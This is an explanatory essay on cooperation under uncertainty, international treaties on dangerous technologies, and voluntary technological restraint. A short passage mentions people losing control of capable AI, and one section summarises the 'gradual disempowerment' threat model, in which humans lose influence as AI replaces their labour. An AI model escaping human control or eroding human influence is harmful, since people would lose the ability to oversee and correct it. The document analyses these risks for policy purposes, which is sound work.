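Governments agreed on 2°C and 1.5°C as limits, but scientists do not know exactly where the most dangerous thresholds lie. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments to test whether this kind of uncertainty makes people less willing to cooperate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that groups cooperated just as well when they did not know how bad a catastrophe would be, but that cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much they had to do to avoid it.

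To find out how much uncertainty it takes, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, had 500 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions, up to ten cheap ones at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players, so a cheap chip cost its buyer a net €0.05 but left the group as a whole €0.40 better off. If a group bought fewer chips than a certain threshold, each of its players lost €15.

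Ten groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. They could avoid the loss if each player spent €6 in total on ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. The other groups knew only a range around 150, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range at the end. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

Suppose that everyone else buys their share and one player thinks of buying one expensive chip fewer. This saves a net €0.95. If the threshold is exactly 150, it also brings on the catastrophe and costs the player €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *R* chips wide, it raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1/*R*, for an expected cost of €15/*R*. Buying the chip is therefore worthwhile only if

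*15/R ≥ 0.95, so R ≤ 15.8.*

With a range of 10 chips, the last chip is worth €1.50 to its buyer, and the game is a stag hunt. With a range of 20, the last chip is worth €7.50 to the group as a whole but only €0.75 to its buyer, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The groups behaved much as this calculation predicts.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Players who bought at least as much as they pledged |
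|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | None for certain; one had about a 7% chance | 18% |

The average threshold and the penalty were the same in every version, but widening the range of possible thresholds from 10 to 20 chips made every group fail. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of crossing a threshold doesn't deter countries, governments need to add their own penalties, like the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

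The cut-off of 15.8 chips depends on the prices that Barrett and Dannenberg chose, so it doesn't show how precisely anyone needs to know a real threshold. But the mechanism should hold more widely, because uncertainty makes it less likely that any one contribution decides the outcome. This is discouraging for new technologies, because climate scientists can study how ice sheets behaved in the distant past, but nobody has past examples from which to estimate how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it.

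Knowing roughly where a threshold lies may do little to help people cooperate. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups shared a natural resource that they could ruin by taking too much. Groups that knew a range for the threshold cooperated about as well as groups that knew only that a threshold existed.

### Can early warnings restore cooperation?

In the 2014 experiment, each group's information stayed the same throughout, but in reality scientists may learn more as a threshold gets closer. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested whether such a warning would help. Its 240 participants played a ten-round game in 40 groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund each round. If the fund ended below the threshold, the players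 lost 90% of their remaining money.

Ten groups knew the threshold was $120, and on average they had a 90% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Ten others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and their chance was 42%. The remaining groups started with the same wide range but received a surprise warning halfway through. When the warning narrowed the range to $84–156, the chance of success was 38%, no better than without a warning. When it narrowed the range to $108–132, players contributed significantly more in the second half, and the chance was 61%.

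The rise from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with ten groups in each condition. Even in the groups with the more precise warning, where everyone could have removed the risk completely by paying $22 in total, only two of the ten groups collected enough.

Uncertainty did less harm here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where almost every group facing a wide range of possible thresholds failed to prevent the catastrophe. One likely reason is that the players could see after each round what the others had contributed. Another is that the range began at zero, so even the first dollar reduced the risk a little. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, so the first 100 chips did not reduce the risk at all.

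A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested the effect of such warnings on 750 people in 150 groups of five. Some groups began by believing that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was around 150. All of the groups that learned it to within 5 tokens contributed at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of groups that received no warning. But only 36% of them reached 150, as did 28% of the groups that learned the threshold to within 15 tokens.

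That was hardly better than the 28% success rate among groups that faced an uncertain threshold of 100–200 tokens from the start. Even when groups knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens, only 64% succeeded, perhaps because they had to give up three-quarters of their money.

The rules of the game help explain why the warnings failed. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. One that had contributed 50 by halfway, and was on course for 100, could reach 150 only if every player contributed the maximum in every remaining round. The warning therefore came just before 150 became impossible to reach. People who receive such a late warning may still have time to prepare for the harm, but they need almost perfect cooperation to prevent it.

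These games involved small sums, and Hurlstone and colleagues caution that nobody can match the games' tokens to real climate costs. The results still weaken the hope that better science alone will get countries to cooperate. A precise warning seems to make people contribute more, but it has to come early enough for the extra contributions to matter.

### Ruin for less than 1% of income

One player's chip might decide the outcome in a group of ten, but one person's choice among billions almost never will. Bostrom illustrates the problem with an imaginary action that almost anyone could take. It would save each person who took it a fraction *X* of their annual income, but it would devastate civilization if half of the world's population took it.

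If *X* were zero, few people would do it, but more would give in as *X* rose. Bostrom guesses that half would do it at a small value of *X*, "perhaps less than 1 per cent", which is less than $400 a year for someone who earns $40,000. His guess fits ordinary experience, since people often choose the cheaper flight or the larger car, knowing that their own choice will make no noticeable difference to the climate.

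Making people less selfish would not help much. Suppose a huge moral improvement doubled the critical value of *X* from 1% to 2%. This would save civilization only if the dangerous action were worth between 1% and 2% of income, because people would still take it if it were worth more.

A small penalty can cancel a small temptation. If an action saves people 0.5% of their income, a reliable tax of 0.6% would remove the reason for taking it. The difficulty is getting enough countries to adopt such a tax. Bostrom points out that even a government that could perfectly enforce its own environmental laws would still need other governments to adopt similar ones.

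Bostrom's more severe version of global warming could also come in two phases. Greenhouse gases would build up for years with little visible effect, and then temperatures would rise sharply. Everyone would keep emitting for the small gain during the first phase, and a harm that had seemed gradual would turn out to be one that appears late.

### Gradual disempowerment

Some AI researchers fear that AI could cause this kind of harm even if no system ever escapes its developers' control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work they are now needed for. Nobody would have to intend this, because each step could be a sensible decision by an employer, an official or a customer.

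Kulveit and colleagues observe that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers and wage-earning customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and civil servants, who can all refuse to cooperate. Writers and artists need an audience, whose tastes affect which ideas spread. People also have formal powers, such as voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think these work better when governments also need voters for other reasons.

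If AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work, companies and governments depend less on ordinary people. Wages make up a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to produce what wage earners want. Strikes don't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies and uses machines for policing has less to fear from angry citizens. Machines could also produce most of the news, entertainment and even companionship, which would give whoever runs them more influence over what people believe.

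Changes in one area can then speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, which makes restrictions less likely, and with fewer restrictions they automate more. Competition makes it hard to opt out. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that requires this may worry about falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity's eventual loss of influence could be permanent and might leave it unable to protect even its basic needs.

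The problem closely resembles climate change. The harm comes from many decisions, most too small to matter on their own, and the benefits arrive before the harm. Each employer who automates a job faces something like Bostrom's *X*. There is also an unknown threshold after which people no longer have enough power to reverse the process.

Climate change, however, is much easier to measure than a loss of human influence, which has no agreed unit like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Economists could track rough indicators, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of tax revenue that comes from workers. Living standards would be a poor guide, because AI could make goods cheaper and people more comfortable while their bargaining power shrank. The harm would appear late if people became poorer only after they had lost the power to demand a share.

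With gradual disempowerment, the delay in responding could also grow as the harm progressed. Unlike climate change, which leaves people able to vote, it would weaken the voters, unions and politicians who would have to stop it.

AI systems that reliably did what people wanted would help, but they would not remove a prisoner's dilemma. The most common objection is that they would prevent all this, because people could ask their AI advisers whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. Such advisers might also make agreements easier to negotiate and monitor. But an employer with such a system may still learn from it that automation is the most profitable choice, just as a driver with a reliable car still adds to the traffic.

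Other critics doubt that AI will make people economically unnecessary. Earlier machines replaced most farm workers in rich countries, and the workers' descendants found other jobs at much higher wages. This is good evidence about machines that do some kinds of work, but weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all kinds, including the new jobs. Even then, customers might prefer human nurses, teachers or performers, though it is unclear whether such jobs could support most of the population.

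A different reply is that people can be powerful without working. Pensioners live on savings and state benefits, and they vote in large numbers. If people owned the companies that ran AI systems, either directly or through a public fund, they could live on the profits. But ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it, and many people own almost nothing. Humanity as a whole might also keep its power while most people lost theirs, because a few owners controlled the machines.

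Oil-rich states are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can raise money without much help from their citizens. Several are dictatorships, which supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But Norway was a stable democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it put much of the income into a public fund. This suggests that citizens can keep control of a government that doesn't need their taxes, at least if they have strong institutions before the money arrives. The test is limited, however, because Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army.

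## Why did some treaties on dangerous technologies work and others fail?

For other dangers, governments have written much stricter treaties than the Paris Agreement, with mixed results. The Montreal Protocol has nearly ended the use of the main gases that destroy the ozone layer. The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly building the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The table compares eight agreements, including one that governments never adopted.

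| Agreement | What it limited, and at what stage | Could others see cheating? | Substitutes | Cost of cheating or staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All work on atomic bombs, a year after the first | Only with inspectors in every country | None | Punishment without a veto | Never adopted |
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Nuclear tests above ground, after hundreds of them | Yes, from fallout | Underground tests | Mostly condemnation | Most testing moved underground |
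| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear states, after five had the bomb | Partly | Protection by an ally | Sanctions, lost allies, sometimes attack | Nine nuclear states |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian limits, 1972–2026 | Missiles and warheads, after both sides had thousands | Yes, by satellite and later by inspection | Weapons outside the limits | The rival builds more too | Deep cuts, then expiry |
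| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons, after several states had made them | Hardly | Nuclear weapons, for some | Very little | Secret Soviet programme |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone-destroying gases, after industries depended on them | Yes, from the air itself | Yes | Lost trade and funding | Near-total phase-out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons, after wide use | Mostly | Conventional weapons | Sanctions, some lost trade | Destruction of all declared stocks, some secret use |
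| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Anti-personnel mines, after wide use | Mostly | Other weapons | Condemnation | Over 160 members, then five withdrawals |

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam because they do not burn and are barely poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. There, ultraviolet light knocks off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms, then loses that oxygen to a loose oxygen atom and can destroy another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules.

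The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. Some CFCs last for about a century, so they would keep destroying ozone long after people stopped using them. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and manufacturers argued that no one had proven that CFCs destroy ozone.

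In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research but set no binding limits. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded very low values too, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Nobody had predicted the hole, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of Antarctic cloud particles. Molina and Rowland were right about chlorine, but the damage came sooner and was far worse over Antarctica than their theory implied.

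Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that would link the ozone hole to chlorine. They agreed to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century, without having to settle the final target first. As the evidence improved, they tightened the limit to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones.

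The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had an unusually strong reason to cut them. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites a US government estimate that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it over $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. If no other country had made cuts, the benefits would still have been over $1.3 trillion, more than 60 times the cost. These figures depend on how economists value lives far in the future, but the benefits would exceed the cost even if the estimates were far off. The United States therefore gained by cutting CFCs no matter what other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma.

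Poorer countries had less reason to join. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 governments added a fund through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. China and India, which had stayed out, then joined. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol also required members to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later to stop buying products containing CFCs from them. Suppose that staying out saves a country $10 million a year but costs it $1 million in lost trade for each member. The country does better outside if there are five members, but better inside if there are twenty. Trade measures of this kind can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a stag hunt, in which each country does best by joining if enough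 others join. The protocol took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first to ratify would not be bound by it alone.

Substitutes made phasing out CFCs affordable. Chemical companies replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which do none. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could expect to sell the replacements. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains, so in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce them too. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

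### How scientists caught the CFC cheats

CFCs spread through the atmosphere, so scientists anywhere can detect emissions by sampling the air. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly than expected since about 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested that the new emissions came from the north.

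Stations in South Korea and Japan recorded bursts of CFC-11 when the wind came from eastern China. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used wind models to trace much of it to two provinces, Shandong and Hebei, and estimated that eastern China accounted for 40–60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas because it was cheaper. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell sharply by 2019.

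The response took about seven years from the start of the rise, which was fast enough because the harm from CFC-11 builds up slowly. The response also depended on monitoring stations downwind. Much of the world has none nearby, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 governments could not agree on how to run new ones. The World Meteorological Organization warns that the existing network is losing its ability to track ozone recovery (Arete News, *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks*, 2026).

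Legal emissions may now matter more than cheating. The Montreal Protocol exempts gases that factories turn into other chemicals, because governments assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and that typically 3.6% leaks. It calculates that if the leaks continue, ozone-destroying chemicals over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073 rather than 2066. In November 2025, governments postponed a decision on the exemption (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

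In 2006 scientists expected that return in 2049, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. By 2022 they expected it in 2066, so recovery was no closer than it had seemed 16 years earlier. But part of the change in the date came from better estimates of how long the gases last, and the air is improving. Ozone-depleting chemicals above Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their levels before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

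The 2022 international assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades, but unusual winds made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, still expects recovery later this century, and one scientist estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine had been at its 2000 level.

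### Nuclear weapons

Atomic bombs had no harmless substitute, and a country that gave them up while its rival cheated could lose a war. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to a UN commission, proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mines. Under his plan, inspectors could enter any country, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked.

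Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviets would have had to stop their own project and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, but then the Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building one. The Soviet Union refused to support the plan, and the Security Council never adopted it. A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin already wanted a bomb of his own.

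Later agreements were narrower. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on enough inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries kept developing new warheads through underground tests. France and China refused to sign, and France tested in the air until 1974 and China until 1980.

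The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear weapons tests, opened for signature in 1996. It has never taken effect because 44 named countries must all ratify it, and some have not. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons between the treaty's opening and 2025. Established nuclear powers had data from hundreds of earlier tests and could use computer simulations instead, so they gave up less by not testing than a newcomer would have.

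The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep the bomb. The other members agreed not to build one, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only member to have left (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). North Korea gave notice in 1993, changed its mind before the notice ran out, announced its withdrawal again in 2003, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

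Inspectors track the uranium and plutonium at sites that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare. A nuclear bomb needs one of these materials, so tracking them can help prevent its development, but this fails if a government hides a site. Iraq ran a large secret enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting the country, and they learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Taiwan also worked towards a bomb after ratifying the treaty. A Taiwanese scientist told the CIA, and in 1988 the United States made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections.

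Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Ten countries have built their own bombs, including South Africa, which made six and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The other 21 to 28 programmes, about 70%, ended without a bomb. That share is a rough measure of restraint, and it overstates how often governments gave up a bomb they could have built, because the count includes programmes that they only considered.

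It is also unclear how many programmes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended. Sweden had largely abandoned its plans by the time it signed, partly because a bomb looked expensive and likely to make the country a target. South Korea gave up its programme in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw its support. For many countries, an ally's nuclear protection has been the closest substitute for a bomb. The treaty therefore depends on alliances that could weaken.

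### Arms control between the two largest arsenals

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range missiles in 1972. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and later treaties added inspections. These agreements and the end of the Cold War helped cut the world's nuclear arsenals from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to roughly 12,000.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American violations, as relations collapsed over the war in Ukraine. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump called for a new treaty instead. New START expired in February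 2026, leaving the two countries without a binding limit on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in decades.

The other main agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. Both sides gave up a possible advantage because each feared that a shield would encourage the other to strike first. The United States withdrew in 2002, after its government became more worried about missiles from smaller hostile states. Cheating on either agreement was fairly easy to detect, and both ended openly after at least one government decided that the terms no longer served its interests.

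### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, but it did not create a body to inspect them. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Even with inspections, cheating would be hard to detect, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow weapons. Inspectors also couldn't rely on measuring stocks of a key material, as they do with enriched uranium, because a few bacteria can multiply into a large stock within days.

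The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep the treaty's records. Soon after signing, it expanded its secret weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Because the convention provided no way to check compliance, even a government willing to give up these weapons if others did had a reason to cheat.

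In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the laboratory, but outside scientists disagreed about the evidence for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its scale. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues confirmed that the laboratory was the source by mapping where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of it.

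Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating inspections to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and could expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. The first objection has some force, because a weak inspection that found nothing could lead governments to believe wrongly that a country was complying. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that governments could use the existing convention to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders, but governments would find even that hard to agree on at present.

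No member has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention. This is weak evidence of compliance, because a country that cheats and is unlikely to get caught has no reason to leave.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has permanent inspectors and bars members from trading certain chemicals with countries outside it. By 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up most of its stock, but kept using chemical weapons against its own people. Inspectors found the evidence, but detection did not protect Syrians because Russia, a powerful ally of their government, blocked the Security Council from punishing it.

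### How long do bans last?

Over 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and together they destroyed more than 55 million mines. Russia, China and the United States stayed out. No country withdrew for a quarter of a century, until Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

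All five countries border Russia, which had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and their governments wanted mines to slow a possible invasion. They had belonged to the treaty for 13 to 22 years. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and if a country at war withdraws, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war ends.

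The ban on mines may be less durable than it looks from the withdrawal of only five countries, about 3% of its members. A single war led several countries to reconsider at once, so anyone estimating how long a ban will last should not treat each member's decision as independent. The countries that left were also the ones most likely to need mines, and a ban prevents less than its membership suggests if it holds only among countries with little use for the weapon.

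The withdrawals offer some reassurance about compliance, because a government that planned to cheat would have had no need to leave publicly. Finland had also destroyed about a million mines. But mines are simple to make and engineers still know how, so Finland can replace them fairly easily, and destroying weapons that can be rebuilt quickly causes little delay.

The length of notice a member must give before withdrawing matters for the same reason. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and their guns, required two years' notice. When Japan gave notice in 1934, its rivals could start planning new battleships long before Japan could finish any. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months, which is long enough to grow a large stock of bacteria but far too short to develop a vaccine. Finke surveyed eight agreements and found that none set specific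 conditions for ending its limits once they were no longer needed. They mainly describe what happens when a dissatisfied member wants to leave.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

It is easy to find treaties that support almost any conclusion, so for a 2022 paper Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected every quantitative study they could find of whether treaties work. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records over ten years and found 224 studies, Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group. About 82 had enough detail for the team to combine their results, he told the science magazine Nautilus, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

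*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only those on trade and finance succeeded consistently. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms, such as penalties for breaking the rules, seemed likely to make other kinds of treaties more effective, so Poirier and Hoffman recommend them to policymakers. Trade agreements have an obvious means of enforcement, since members can raise tariffs against a country that cheats. The Montreal Protocol also used trade pressure, to protect the ozone layer.

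This is the broadest evidence available, but countries choose which treaties to join. Governments that already intend to comply may be more willing to accept penalties, which would make the penalties look more effective than they are. Treaties that every country has joined leave no outsiders for comparison, so the usual methods are hard to apply to the Montreal Protocol, probably the clearest success. An average across treaties on human rights, health and trade is also weak evidence about a ban on one particular technology. The results support the claim that signing a treaty is not enough more strongly than the claim that bans on dangerous technologies usually fail.

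### The conditions for success

The treaties in the table suggest that compliance depends most on how easily cheating can be detected, and how long members stay depends most on the value of what they gave up. Factories that released CFCs left evidence in the air, whereas the Soviet germ programme stayed largely hidden for years. Russia and the United States could check each other's missiles but still let the limits on them expire. The five countries that left the landmine treaty did so because mines had become valuable to them again.

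Substitutes keep the value of a restricted technology low. Penalties for countries outside a treaty help when its members have something those countries want, such as trade, money or military protection. They work poorly against a great power or its close ally, as Syria showed. It also helps if a strong country gains by acting alone, as the United States did with CFCs, because it can start without waiting for other countries to commit.

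Very few cases support these conclusions. Four of the eight agreements concern nuclear weapons and involve many of the same governments, so they are not independent tests. Only the Montreal Protocol combined easy detection, good substitutes and strong penalties, and it was the only one to achieve almost everything its members wanted. Nobody can tell from a single success whether all three conditions were necessary. It may have mattered just as much that a few companies made most CFCs, or that nobody could use CFCs to win a war.

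Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they tend to choose bans they expect to find tolerable. These treaties may therefore have succeeded more often than treaties on a technology that governments badly wanted would. In all eight cases, somebody had built the technology before negotiations began, so none shows whether a treaty can prevent the first working example.

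## Have people given up technologies they could have built?

People have also restrained technologies without a treaty between governments. Scientists have paused their own experiments, voters have closed power stations and ethics boards have slowed medical trials. Other cases are weaker examples of restraint than they seem, because people abandon most inventions for ordinary reasons such as cost.

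An abandoned technology is good evidence that people can hold back only if it meets four conditions:

1. The technology was feasible.
2. Someone who could have built or used it stood to gain.
3. Fear of harm was a main reason for holding back.
4. The restraint held, at least until people had dealt with the danger.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a similar test but counts only fears about harm to others. The table applies the four conditions to eight cases.

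| Case | Stage when people held back | Feasible? | Did someone stand to gain? | Was fear a main reason? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–76 | First working example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until rules replaced it |
| Human germline editing, since 2018 | First working example | Yes, but unreliable | Few patients, perhaps many others | Yes | As far as anyone knows |
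| Solar geoengineering | Working components | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Mostly, but it is weakening |
| Nuclear power in Italy, since 1987 | Wide use | Yes | Yes | Yes | So far |
| Nuclear power in Germany, since 2011 | Dependence | Yes | Yes | Yes | So far |
| Challenge trials for Covid vaccines, 2020 | Wide use, for other diseases | Yes, but perhaps not in time | Yes | Yes | For about a year |
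| Radiological weapons, 1940s–50s | First working example | Yes | Doubtful | No | Yes, in the countries that tried them |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft, 1961 | Working components | Doubtful | Doubtful | Partly | Yes |

Only the recombinant DNA pause and the two nuclear power decisions clearly meet all four conditions. Italy and Germany each gave up nuclear power on their own, and France's reactors show that they could have continued. Worldwide restraint is the most valuable kind, but it is also the hardest to prove, because nobody builds the technology and shows that it was feasible.

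### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign DNA, and many laboratories could soon do similar work.

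In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated any danger. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) states that everyone observed the moratorium, though nobody was inspecting laboratories to check.

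About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to restart most of the experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier work. The riskiest permitted experiments needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

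Several things made this pause easier than most. It was short, it covered only a few experiments, and scientists expected to resume them. Few laboratories had the skills, and most depended on public money. Genentech, the first big company to use the method, was founded only in April 1976. Many scientists also hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from regulating them. The meeting left out biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its germ-weapons programme at the time.

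The epidemics that people feared never came. The National Institutes of Health began to relax the rules in 1978, and laboratories all over the world now use these methods every day. The fears about most of the experiments were probably unfounded. But the pause delayed biologists by less than two years, and its benefits would have far outweighed that delay if they had been right to worry.

### Gene-edited babies

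Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child can pass the changes on to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientific bodies had already said that such a step would be irresponsible, but one determined scientist could still take it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that China also changed its law, and that He Jiankui has returned to gene-editing research without the government's support.

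In March 2019 a group of 18 scientists and ethicists, including some inventors of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, called for a moratorium of about five years. The group wanted governments to declare publicly that they would not allow anyone to use germline editing to make children (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). Governments never agreed on a worldwide moratorium, but many countries already had their own bans.

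The American ban on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is fragile, because it would lapse if Congress failed to renew it even once. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that the ban rests on about 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for roughly a decade. They stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering any proposal to start such a pregnancy. Patents provide a second barrier, because the Broad Institute, which licenses newer versions of CRISPR, forbids its licensees to use them for germline editing.

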